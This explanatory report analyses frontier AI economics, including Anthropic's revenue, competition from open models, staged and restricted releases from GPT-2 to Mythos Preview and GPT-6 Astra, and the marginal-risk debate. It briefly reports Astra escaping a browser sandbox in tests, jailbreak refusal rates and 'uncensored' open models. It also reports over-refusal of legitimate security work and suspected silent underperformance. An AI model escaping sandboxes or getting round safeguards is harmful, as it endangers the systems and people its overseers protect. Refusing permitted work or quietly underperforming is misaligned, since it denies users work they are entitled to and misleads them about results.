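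| Customers who find it hard to leave | Switching would cost them time, money or reliability | Customers quickly move their spending when a better or cheaper model appears |
| Power to charge above cost | The price of an answer is well above the cost of producing it | The margin shrinks, even on the newest models |

Price cuts alone don't show that a company has lost its power to charge above cost. Suppose a developer spends $1 answering a batch of requests and charges $2. If better chips and software cut the cost to 10 cents and the developer lowers the price to 40 cents, customers pay 80% less, but the developer's margin rises from 50% of the price to 75%. It now earns 30 cents a batch instead of a dollar, so it has to sell more than three times as many batches to make the same profit.

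A company can also lose part of its lead without losing income. If its lead shrinks from twelve months to six while its market triples, it may well earn more. Conversely, a company that keeps its full lead will earn less if customers decide that last year's capability is all they need.

### Anthropic's revenue since 2023

The best evidence on income comes from the prospectus Anthropic filed in October 2026, a document that American regulators require before a company sells shares to the public. OpenAI has put off its listing until 2027, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*, so it has not had to publish similar accounts. The figures below come from Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses and $131.7 billion cash pile* and, for the third quarter, the same outlet's *Anthropic revised S-1*.

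| Period | Revenue | Operating loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million | $551 million |
| 2024 | $386 million | $2,980 million |
| 2025 | $4,585 million | $8,060 million |
| First half of 2026 | $16,286 million | $693 million |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $16,960 million | $567 million |

American rules require an audit of the annual figures in a prospectus but not of part-year figures, so the 2026 rows are best treated as unaudited. The operating loss is how much the cost of running the business exceeded revenue. The net loss for the first half of 2026 was far larger, at $80.7 billion, and Nolan (2026) put it in the headline of *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*. About $72.4 billion of it was an accounting charge, mainly because investors' notes, which convert into shares, became more valuable as Anthropic's valuation rose.

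Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue is about $68 billion, more than 1,600 times its 2023 revenue. Over the same years, open models improved from rough imitations of ChatGPT to Kimi K3.1 Pro. Any customers Anthropic lost to open models were far too few to stop its growth.

Revenue doesn't show whether customers pay more than it costs to serve them. Anthropic spent 201% of its revenue on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2025 and 55% a year later, according to The Indian Express in *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. This spending seems to include training new models, so the margin on serving customers is probably better than these percentages suggest. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 but then returned to a loss as its costs jumped, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and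 costs jumped in the third quarter*.

Anthropic's growth also slowed, from 145% in the second quarter to less than 50% in the third. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz attributes this to a period when Anthropic's models were less attractive than competitors'. He says people disliked several versions of Claude Opus while OpenAI's Astra was impressive. He also mentions concerns about how long Anthropic keeps Fable users' data, and says demand dips in the summer. If he is right, Anthropic's main commercial trouble that quarter came from another proprietary developer, not from open models.

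### Customers who paid more for a lower score

OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to hundreds of models, allows a more direct test of the memo's prediction. Its customers reach every model through the same connection, so they can easily switch. Eastwood reports in *AI open models have benefits. So why aren’t they more widely used?* that proprietary models accounted for about 80% of OpenRouter's tokens and nearly 96% of its revenue from May to September 2025. A million tokens cost $1.86 on average from a proprietary model and 23 cents from an open one.

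These figures come from *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025). Nagle and Yue cite the memo as the best-known example of the belief that price and performance should largely decide which model people use. To test that belief, they looked for proprietary models that cost more than an open alternative and scored lower on benchmarks. If the memo were right, hardly anyone would have used those models.

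Many customers used closed models when better and cheaper open models were available. Switching could have cut their average spending by more than 70% and raised benchmark performance by more than 14%. Nagle and Yue estimated that the same change across the whole market would have saved customers $24.8 billion in 2025. Other methods gave estimates from $20.1 billion to $48.3 billion. Nagle is also chief economist of the Linux Foundation, which promotes open-source software.

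The estimate leaves out the cost of switching, which Nagle accepts as a good reason for some companies to stay with their current models. It also assumes that benchmark scores measure what customers want. Nagle told Eastwood that the difference in scores is too small for most organisations to need to pay six times as much. But open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, and a small difference can matter a lot in work with many steps. A hypothetical model that gets each step right 99% of the time would complete fifty steps without an error in 61% of attempts, compared with 36% for a model that gets each step right 98% of the time.

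A defender of the memo could reply that its prediction applies only to free models of similar quality, and that free models in 2025 did not really meet that condition. That may be true, but a defender who argues this can't also use benchmark scores to show that open models have caught up.

### Usage and prices in 2026

These results predate the strongest open models. Cloutier and colleagues claim that nobody used DeepSeek-R1 for economically valuable work, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agentic tasks that drove Anthropic's rapid revenue growth.

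Use of open models has grown a lot since then. They handled nearly a third of OpenRouter's tokens by late 2025, and their share kept rising through June 2026, according to Business Standard's summary of Mozilla's report on open-source AI. In June, the five models that processed the most tokens were all open-weight by Mozilla's count, although one of them, Owl Alpha, was a test model whose developer was anonymous.

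Spending has shifted to open models much less than usage has. At Vercel, which routes software developers' requests to different models, open models' share of the text rose from 13% in April 2026 to more than half in August, TechCentral.ie reports. Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the spending.

Proprietary developers have also cut prices. OpenAI cut the price of one of its flagship models by 80% in July, and Anthropic reduced the price of Claude Opus by 20% in September. Competition from open models may have forced these cuts, but OpenAI and Anthropic also compete with each other. If their computing costs also fell, they may have kept their margins.

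The price of a fixed level of capability has fallen much further. Mozilla found that performance comparable to GPT-4 cost about $20 per million tokens three years ago and costs about 40 cents now. Morningstar, an investment research company, found that the price of the same level of performance fell from $17 per million tokens at the end of 2024 to 50 cents.

Mozilla attributes much of the fall in prices to open models, especially Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek's models in 2024. Companies that host the same open model undercut one another until the price is close to the cost of computing. A proprietary developer with a model of the same quality has to lower its price too or lose the customers who care most about price.

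The best open models are much more expensive than these figures might suggest. K3.1 Pro costs half as much as Claude Opus 5.5, a much smaller discount than the 2025 average on OpenRouter. The model's size is probably part of the reason, since every host has to pay for the chips to run it.

### How a marketplace sample misleads

In *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026) estimate that OpenRouter handles about 2% of the world's tokens. They warn that developers and other sophisticated users are probably overrepresented among its customers. About 70% of accounts use models from at least two providers. People who join a marketplace to switch between models are more likely than most to try an open one.

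The sample also leaves out people who subscribe to ChatGPT or Claude and companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. For both reasons, OpenRouter's figures probably overstate open models' share of the paid market. But the figures also exclude open models that people run on their own machines, a use that Nagle and Yue consider nearly impossible to measure completely. This use brings in no revenue for companies that sell access to models, but some of it may replace use of proprietary models.

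Open models' share of usage also depends on whether it is measured in tokens or requests. An agent working on a programming task may read the same files many times and use far more tokens than a person asking a question. Borri and colleagues found that requests in which a model uses an outside tool accounted for almost no tokens in 2024 but about half of all tokens by April 2026. Open models do a disproportionate share of this work. In Mozilla's data, American proprietary developers still led by number of requests, with Google at 28.7% and Anthropic and OpenAI together at about 20%.

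OpenRouter's data can also make customers seem less sensitive to price than they are. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens, compared many models and found that a 10% lower price went with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. It concludes that proprietary developers can still charge high prices for important work. But better models tend to be both more expensive and more popular, so comparing different models hides the effect of price. To measure that effect, researchers would need to track how much a model is used when its price changes but its quality does not.

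### Why revenue grows while prices fall

Lambert describes two forces that together explain falling prices and rising revenue. The best proprietary models keep making more valuable tasks possible, and some buyers, including Lambert, keep paying for the most capable model. But once an open model can do a task, the cost of that task drops sharply.

On this account, a company that sells the best model keeps each advantage for only a few months. Customers pay a high price for work that no other model can do reliably. When an open model can do the same work, the price of that work falls towards the cost of computing, and the company needs a new model that can do something else. Its future income therefore depends on whether better models keep making new tasks possible that people will pay for.

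Anthropic says that more than 80% of its revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old. This is consistent with customers paying for new capability. However, many customers routinely move to the newest version and might do so even if the older model had no open competitor.

Cloutier and colleagues measured how long open models took to match the first proprietary model of each new era. Open models took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's first reasoning model. In the current era of agents, they took 4.8 months to pass Claude Opus 4.5 and 6 months to pass GPT-5.2. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the catch-up time halves with each era. But three eras are very few for a trend, and only the Opus figure is close to half of 8.5 months.

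OpenAI and Anthropic have also been releasing new models faster. The average time between their releases fell from 120 days in the previous era to 51 days in the era of agents. At that pace, they would release nearly three models in the 4.8 months that open models needed to pass Opus 4.5. This may be one reason Cloutier and colleagues, whose company sells a financial model of OpenAI and Anthropic, think their results are less worrying for the two companies than they first appear.

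### What a shorter lead costs

An example with invented numbers shows how the length of a lead affects income. Suppose a model costs $1.5 billion to train. While it leads, it earns $500 million a month after the cost of serving customers. Once an open model matches it, competition reduces this to $50 million a month. If the lead lasts L months, the model's income over a year, in millions of dollars, is:

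**income = 500 × L + 50 × (12 − L)**

The table compares a four-month lead with a twelve-month lead. In the last row, the developer replaces its model every four months, just as open models catch up, and all its customers move to the replacement.

| Invented case | Income in a year | Cost of training | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, four-month lead | $2.4 billion | $1.5 billion | $0.9 billion |
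| One model, twelve-month lead | $6.0 billion | $1.5 billion | $4.5 billion |
| Three models, four-month lead each | $6.0 billion | $4.5 billion | $1.5 billion |

With a single model, the shorter lead reduces the developer's income by 60% and its profit after training costs by 80%. Replacing the model every four months restores all the income, but the developer then has to pay for three models, and its profit is a third of what it would be with a twelve-month lead. Revenue would be the same in those two cases, so it would not show the difference in profit.

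Growth can make up for this. If each new model opened up enough new work to earn 50% more a month than the last, the three models would bring in $9.5 billion and leave $5 billion after costs. That is more than the developer would keep from a twelve-month lead in a market that wasn't growing. If the new models did nothing customers wanted that open models didn't already do, the developer would earn $50 million a month, or $600 million a year, and could not pay for even one of them.

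Malik Ahmed Khan of Morningstar says that even a 90% price cut would not shrink total spending on AI if usage kept growing at its current pace. That would protect the industry's revenue, but profit also depends on how fast costs fall and how often each company has to train a new model to keep its customers.

### What keeps customers from leaving

A developer can also keep customers after losing its lead if switching is difficult enough. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), a note for investors, gives a benchmark lead a half-life of six to twelve months but says switching costs don't fade in the same way. It describes Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, as the company's real moat because customers have built it into the systems they use to test and release software.

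Tools of this kind also make a model more useful. Cloutier and colleagues found that Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on their own tests, but they still preferred Fable for daily work, partly because of Claude Code. A *harness* is the software that lets a model use tools and keep track of a task. Mozilla describes how an outside team's harness beat a laboratory's own by almost 22 percentage points on a coding benchmark. Within two months, the laboratory had adapted its harness to its latest model and overtaken the best outside one.

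Anthropic's contracts offer less protection. *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026) reports that many customers have no long-term commitment and could cut their spending at any time, and that the five largest customers account for about 25% of revenue. Anthropic earns most of its revenue by charging for use, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*, so a customer can send half its requests elsewhere without cancelling anything.

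Anthropic reports a *net revenue retention* of about 900%, meaning that customers who together spent $100 a year earlier now spend about $900, after accounting for any who left or cut back. Existing customers have found much more use for Claude, but they may still find it easy to leave. A company that has just begun to use agents might increase its spending ninefold with both Anthropic and a competitor. A better sign of attachment is that more than half of the customers who spend at least $100,000 a year now use both Anthropic's platform and one of its applications, up from around 30% at the end of 2025.

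Mozilla's survey of more than 1,410 developers suggests that support matters too. About 79% of the developers used open models somewhere in their work, mostly for lower cost or privacy. But only 51% of organisations that adopted open models put them into production, compared with 63% for proprietary models, according to Business Standard. Mozilla advocates open models, so its results are most convincing where they favour proprietary ones.

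The success rate with proprietary models was 54% at small companies and 73% at those with more than 1,000 employees. With open models, the rates were 53% and 57%. Mozilla's explanation is that large companies can buy support for proprietary models, while the market for help with open ones is less developed. AI projects reached production 67% of the time when an established technology vendor helped, and 33% of the time when companies built them entirely by themselves. Companies that hire vendors may differ in other ways, so the vendors' help may account for only part of the difference.

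Companies can sell support for a model whose weights are public. Nagle compares the hosts of open models to Red Hat, which built a business on support and training for the free Linux operating system. If these hosts learn to serve large customers as well as OpenAI and Anthropic do, proprietary developers could lose income even if open models never get closer to proprietary ones in capability.

Anthropic would find a loss of income hard to absorb because of its spending commitments. Its amended filing lists about $895.4 billion of them, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. That is more than 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. The company can cancel some of these contracts, but it has to pay at least $417 billion regardless of its sales.

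## What staged and restricted release are meant to achieve

A company gives up income when it withholds a model that customers would pay for. Developers have still withheld models since 2019 for several reasons, some of which make sense only if competitors also hold back or are far enough behind.

### From fully closed to fully open

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) divides the ways of releasing a model into six levels. At every level, Solaiman sees a trade-off between limiting the risk of harm and keeping power from concentrating in a few companies. The first column of the table uses her names for the levels, and the other columns follow from who holds the weights.

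| Level | Can the developer observe use? | Can it change the safeguards? | Can it withdraw access? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed (staff only) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gradual or staged | Depends on whether each stage is a service or a download | Same | Same |
| Hosted (through the developer's own web page or app) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cloud-based or API (through customers' software) | Mostly, though some customers have agreements that no data is kept | Yes | Yes |
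| Downloadable | No | Only in later versions | No |
| Fully open (with code and training data) | No | Only in later versions | No |

Staged access is a timetable that a developer can apply to a service or to a series of downloads. With downloads, the developer can withhold later releases but can't take back copies people already have.

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) describes the middle of this range as letting people use a model at arm's length. The aim is to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading while keeping the safe ones available. This requires the developer to limit what users do with the model and to stop them from getting around those limits by altering or reverse-engineering it. Shevlane concludes that cloud services are much better suited to this than software that runs on the user's own machine.

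In 2023, Meta released LLaMA to approved researchers by giving each of them a copy of the weights. Meta could choose who received the weights first, but it couldn't control what happened to them afterwards, and they soon leaked. If the researchers had instead used LLaMA on Meta's servers, they would have had no weights to leak, but they also couldn't have examined or retrained the model freely, which was much of the reason for giving it to them.

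### GPT-2, 2019

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue an opening sentence with a page of fairly coherent text. It published only the smallest of four versions because it feared people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others and automate abuse. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the project, presents the time between releases as a chance to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew. A later survey, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), describes the aim as gaining time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt.

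| Released in 2019 | Parameters | Credibility of its text, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | – |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| 20 August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

By August OpenAI had four research partners studying both the 774-million-parameter version and the unreleased largest one. Cornell University examined whether readers believed the models' text, and the Middlebury Institute studied how terrorists and extremists might use the models. The University of Oregon looked for bias. The University of Texas at Austin tested whether software could still recognise the output after someone had fine-tuned the models on a specialised subject. OpenAI planned to publish the largest version within a few months, but said that a partner's findings or malicious use of the August release could change this plan.

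In Cornell's survey, the step from 355 to 774 million parameters raised the credibility score by 0.65 points, while the final step, to the largest model, added only 0.19. OpenAI took this as a reason to release the largest model, since it would not make fake text much more convincing than the model already in circulation did.

Other findings were more worrying. The Middlebury team fine-tuned GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist material, and it wrote propaganda for each ideology. OpenAI's detector recognised about 95% of the largest model's text, which the company considered too low for the detector to be used alone. Suppose a website has a million posts, 10,000 of them written by GPT-2, and a detector correctly classifies 95% of both human and GPT-2 posts. It would catch 9,500 of the GPT-2 posts but also flag 49,500 posts written by people. OpenAI had estimated in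 August that a working detector would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate.

OpenAI found no strong evidence that GPT-2 had been misused, only some discussion of using it for spam and phishing. But it could have missed misuse, because it had no record of what people did with the models they downloaded, and its detector couldn't reliably identify text the models produced. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not know of every threat.

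Outsiders built their own version of the largest GPT-2 model before OpenAI released the original. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen were master's students at Brown University with no experience of language modelling. Some time after the August release, they and their colleagues published the weights of their 1.5-billion-parameter model, described in *OpenGPT-2*. They adapted the code of Grover, a similar model from the University of Washington and Ai2, and rebuilt OpenAI's training data by collecting web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Their model predicted text about as well as GPT-2 on most of the datasets they tried. Training used about $50,000 worth of cloud computing, which Google provided.

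The two graduate students who recreated GPT-2 argued that delaying a release protects people only if the model is hard to copy. They also thought that large language models were the best available tool for detecting machine-written text, so publishing one would help defenders. Analytics India Magazine's *OpenAI’s Strategy Questioned As Grad Students Recreate The Infamous GPT-2* reports that they wanted to show that such work did not require an elite laboratory. The $50,000 cost of recreating the model would still have deterred a casual spammer in 2019, but not a government with a propaganda budget.

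OpenAI did not dispute that GPT-2 could be copied. By August it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model, and by November other developers had released larger ones. At least the last stage of its release can therefore have prevented very little. OpenAI continued the staged release mainly to give the field a complete example of the method.

Critics thought OpenAI had overstated the danger from the start, and what followed mostly supports them, since GPT-2 caused no known wave of disinformation. Jack Clark, who worked at OpenAI at the time and later co-founded Anthropic, has looked back on the episode and warned against using "imagined future risks" to justify policy in the present, because people are poor at predicting when such risks will arrive and how severe they will be (quoted in Willison, 2024). But nobody could be sure in February 2019 that the danger was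 overstated, and OpenAI released the full model about nine months later, so the delay did little harm even if it was unnecessary.

### Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra, 2026

The case for restricting Claude Mythos Preview rested on what the model had already done. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced the restricted programme on 7 April, listed flaws that the model had found and maintainers had since repaired. One 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Anthropic claimed that the model had found thousands of serious flaws in total, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Outsiders could check the repaired flaws, but they had no such way to check OpenAI's fears in 2019.

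Anthropic had no plans to release Mythos Preview generally. It said that other developers would soon have similar models, some of whom might not handle them carefully, and that defenders should use the time until then to find and fix what vulnerabilities they could. Willison (2026) accepted this reasoning on the day of the announcement in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

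OpenAI held back part of GPT-6 Astra. *Path to Astra*, which OpenAI published on 1 September 2026, rated the model "Critical" in cybersecurity under the company's own safety rules, the first of its models to reach that level. A model qualifies if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a protected target when given only the goal. In OpenAI's tests, Astra broke out of a browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the computer underneath.

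The table shows how the two companies widened access.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Who got access |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Mythos Preview | 11 named partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software |
| 2 June | Mythos Preview | About 150 more organisations in over 15 countries |
| 9 June | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | The public got Fable 5, with some cybersecurity and biology requests blocked; users of Mythos Preview were offered Mythos 5 |
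| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | Selected organisations first, then paying ChatGPT customers and API developers; advanced cyber functions only for a small group of testers |
| 6 October | Anthropic's strongest models | Security teams that qualify for one of three tiers |
| 5 November | GPT-6 Cyber | A limited number of OpenAI's security customers |

For the June expansion, Anthropic looked for organisations where an attack on their code would be catastrophic for others. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that a major attack on most partners could affect more than 100 million people. Many were in power, water, healthcare and communications. The Financial Times reported that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, also had access, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

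In August Anthropic added a form of access that Solaiman's levels don't distinguish. It let customers of Claude Security, a tool that scans their code, use Mythos 5 for the scans. They receive a list of flaws and suggested repairs, but can't give Mythos 5 instructions. Anthropic argues in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that most of the danger lies in direct access, where a malicious user can steer the model towards an attack.

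The October tiers are based on the work a team does. Defense Access is for teams investigating incidents and checking their own systems, and Red Team Access adds simulated attacks on systems the team has permission to test. Specialized Access, which has the fewest blocks, is for organisations authorised to test systems such as power grids and flight software. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the US government jointly review each applicant for this tier.

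In August OpenAI expanded Daybreak, its programme for defenders. Daybreak Blue gave members the company's general model at the time without the filters on cybersecurity requests, and Daybreak Red gave them models trained specially for security work. Astra went to Daybreak organisations first, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Its advanced cyber functions were to reach Daybreak Blue only after the small group of testers had tried them. By November OpenAI had also given its cyber models to European agencies, including ENISA and the national cyber agencies of France, Germany and Poland, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*.

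Holding back some functions lets a company sell the rest of the model, but the restriction then depends on how well the safeguards work. When OpenAI tried to trick Astra into helping with forbidden cyber requests, the model refused 91.5% of the time, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Separate filters and monitoring have to deal with the rest. By contrast, an organisation outside Project Glasswing could not send requests to Mythos Preview.

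### Four purposes

A developer may restrict a model to find out how people misuse it before everyone has it. If the model runs on the developer's service, the developer can read requests, notice a new kind of abuse and adjust the safeguards, whatever its competitors do. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes how Astra refuses a wider range of requests from users the company has flagged as high risk. The company could not do this with a downloaded copy. But the choice of early users limits what a company can learn. Anthropic will learn a lot about what Mythos Preview can do from a bank that scans its own software, but very little about how a criminal would try to deceive the model. Anthropic planned to introduce its new safeguards with an upcoming Claude Opus model, so it could improve them on a model that posed less risk than Mythos Preview.

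Another purpose of staged and restricted release is to give defenders lead time, and how much they get depends heavily on competitors. The lead time ends as soon as anyone offers a comparable model without safeguards, so it lasts only while every competitor is either behind or deliberately holding back. In June 2026, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027.

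Defenders also have to use the lead time to repair flaws, because attackers can exploit any that remain when it ends. Project Glasswing's partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, by Anthropic's count. The company said in June that verifying, reporting and repairing flaws had become harder than finding them.

Some developers stage or restrict a release mainly so that they can reverse it later. The US export-control order of 12 June forced Anthropic to do so at short notice. The order barred only foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the company had to disable both models for every customer to comply. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic restored Fable 5 at the end of the month, after the government had relaxed the controls.

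A switch like this works without competitors' cooperation. It may not prevent harm, though, because a user who loses one model may find another that is just as good. Switching a model off also can't recall what it has already produced, such as a working attack or a collection of answers for distillation. Reversibility is most valuable when a developer discovers after release that its model can do something nobody had tested for.

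The remaining purpose, setting an example, succeeds only if other developers follow. OpenAI had some success with GPT-2. Hugging Face and Grover's developers adopted similar staged releases, and the Israeli company AI21 published only a small version of its own text generator, citing the sizes that others had released. Gokaslan and Cohen did the opposite, though they had seen the same example. In April 2026 Anthropic invited other companies to help set industry standards, and by June the leading laboratories were converging on selective access, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). But the two companies might have arrived at this policy independently, since OpenAI was already vetting security researchers for its own models, and selective access also lets a company charge for capabilities it considers too dangerous to sell to everyone.

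### Who chooses, and who is turned away

Selective access gives a developer considerable power over another industry. Axios reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. A security firm with access can find flaws and build products that competitors without it can't match. The developer also has its own interest in who gets access. OpenAI sees sales of defensive security as a critical source of revenue, according to Fortune (2026), so its best customers may not always be the defenders who most deserve access.

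Outsiders can't easily judge how well Anthropic chose the new participants in June, because it declined to name them, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) notes. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* proposed in 2021 that a neutral board decide who gets early access. Such a board would also protect testers who worry that they will lose their place if they write an unflattering report. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) similarly recommends standard procedures for granting access to academic researchers, so that access does not deepen the inequalities between institutions. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body might eventually take over large cybersecurity projects like Glasswing, but for now the companies decide who gets access, in some cases together with the US government.

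Money can solve part of the problem. Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in credits for Mythos Preview, and OpenAI committed $1 billion through *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* to subsidised access, training and support for essential services. Neither helps a defender who fails the vetting. Individual researchers can apply for Anthropic's Defense Access if they have a record of reporting flaws, but they can't have Red Team Access. Even approved users depend on a service that someone else can switch off, as happened to customers of Fable and Mythos in June.

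Restrictions also hinder ordinary security work. To repair a flaw, a defender often has to prove that it can be exploited, and asking a model for help with that looks much like a request from a criminal. By August, many defenders were facing high refusal rates across the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). OpenAI warned that Astra's checks could interrupt legitimate work, sometimes including work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

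In a published test of how much the tiers matter, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5.5 ten simulated multi-stage cyber operations and let it try each one five times at each level of access. Without special access, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first request. With Defense Access, they blocked 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. With Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34. The test shows how much independent researchers who test systems with the owners' permission lose by being ineligible for Red Team Access. It doesn't measure how often the safeguards stop a team from checking its own software, because it used attack exercises, which Defense Access is not meant to cover.

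Safeguards that work silently may be worse than an open refusal. In *Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up*, Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini complain that leading models sometimes do worse at security work without explanation. Their company, Hacktron, sells security testing and compared several models on 15 known flaws in a small web application. Claude Opus 4.8 found 6 of them, fewer than the older Claude Sonnet 4.6, which found 11, and the open-weight DeepSeek V4, which found 8. They suspect hidden safeguards, but consider it equally possible that Opus identified real flaws and then wrongly dismissed them. A test on one small application can't settle which explanation is right, and customers can't inspect the service to find out.

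Some researchers say the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the refusals removed, according to TechCrunch reporting cited in The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026).

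## The argument that available open models make restriction pointless

The 2023 Google memo that Patel and Ahmad published dealt with responsible release in two sentences. In a list of problems that open-source developers had overcome, its author called this one "obviated" rather than "solved", since whole websites already offered unrestricted image models and text models were close behind. Later in the memo, the author called a company's control over how people use its models "a fiction", because anyone who wanted a language model for a forbidden purpose could use a free one instead.

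Written out in full, the argument is:

1. An open model can do the harmful task.
2. The people who would misuse AI can get that model and run it.
3. If another model refused to help them, they would switch to the open one.
4. Restricting the other model therefore prevents no harm.

For some harms this is a good argument. By early 2024 people were using open image models to make sexual pictures of real people without their consent. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) pointed out that many of these models ran on a phone or a laptop. Better safeguards on future models would not affect the ones already in circulation, and a company that blocked such requests on its own service could not stop people from making the pictures elsewhere. For other harms, the argument's premises are much weaker.

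### Where the premises fail

The argument holds only if the open model can do the harmful task itself, and a high average score doesn't establish that. Kimi K3, for example, was much further behind at attacking the Chrome browser than on general indexes. Even "hacking" is too broad to describe a task. Kapoor and colleagues complain that researchers often lump different cyber threats together, although writing malware and finding software flaws need separate analysis.

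Downloading a model is also much easier than running it, and most people can use the largest open models only through a host. Hosts know which models they are running, and Kapoor and colleagues suggest that developers could work with them on monitoring. A misuser can avoid hosts by running a small model, but small models can do less. The argument requires the same model to be both capable and easy to access, but people who make it sometimes cite the ability of the largest open model and the easy access of one that fits on a laptop.

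Lack of skill is a weaker barrier than lack of hardware, because one expert can publish an altered model for everyone else to use. "Uncensored" versions of many open models were already public when Wallace, Watkins and colleagues studied the problem for OpenAI in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025).

The memo offers no evidence that people would switch to open models. Determined criminals probably would, but a good deal of misuse is probably opportunistic. Someone who is angry with a former partner, or tempted by easy money, asks the chatbot already on their phone and may give up if it refuses. Suppose a service refuses 1,000 such people and 200 of them switch to an open model. The restriction has still stopped 800 people, but it has probably prevented less than 80% of the harm, because the 200 are likely to include the most skilled and persistent. It would prevent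 an even smaller share of the gravest harms, because few people would attempt those on a whim.

The memo's author also thought that tight control makes open alternatives more attractive. If frequent refusals drive ordinary users to open models, more people will learn to run them and publish instructions, which would also make it easier for people with harmful aims to switch.

Even if all the premises hold, the argument applies only to what open models can already do. OpenAI rates GPT-6 Astra "Critical" in cybersecurity, for example. Until an open model reaches that level, someone Astra refuses to help has no open equivalent to switch to. Once one does, the argument will apply to Astra, but it won't apply to any new ability of Astra's successor until open models match that too.

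### Measuring what a release adds

*Marginal risk* is the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing models and other tools. Assessing it replaces the memo's all-or-nothing claim with the question of how much harm a release adds. Kapoor and colleagues set out six steps for this assessment, based on how computer security specialists analyse threats, and tried them on two kinds of misuse. The table summarises their February 2024 analysis.

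| Step | Automated search for software flaws | Sexual images altered without consent |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the threat | Hackers, small groups or states look for flaws to exploit | Individuals or online groups make images of people they know or of public figures |
| Existing risk without open models | Attackers already have automated tools, some of them free | Photoshop and face-swapping; one Telegram bot had made over 100,000 images |
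| Existing defences | Layers of protection; rewards for people who report flaws | Online platforms take down known images |
| Evidence of marginal risk | No known case of successful malicious use | Vast numbers of images, and real victims |
| Ease of defending against the new risk | Defenders can use the same models and have better access to their own systems | Hard, though platforms can act against models made for this purpose and against the images |
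| Uncertainties and assumptions | Defenders keep better access to the best tools; the balance does not shift dramatically | Models already released will stay in use whatever later ones do |
| Judgement | Low marginal risk | Considerable marginal risk |

The low risk rating for software flaws depended on the assumption that better models would not upset the balance between attackers and defenders. Claude Mythos Preview cast doubt on that assumption two years later, so the rating is a poor guide to 2026 models. Kapoor and colleagues had expected the risk to change as models and defences evolved.

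The result also depends on the baseline. An open model can give accurate information about viruses that could cause a pandemic, but so can the public internet. Two studies from early 2024, cited by Kapoor and colleagues, found that language models did not significantly improve access to the information needed for a biological attack compared with the internet. An assessor can also compare an open release with a restricted release of the same model. That requires finding out how well the restricted service's safeguards work, since people can get around those too.

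Kapoor and colleagues found that six of seven earlier studies of misuse had left out part of this analysis. The gaps meant that the studies on their own had not shown an increase in risk, but they didn't prove that the risks were small. More than two years later, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) still found that most evaluations did not systematically compare models with existing alternatives.

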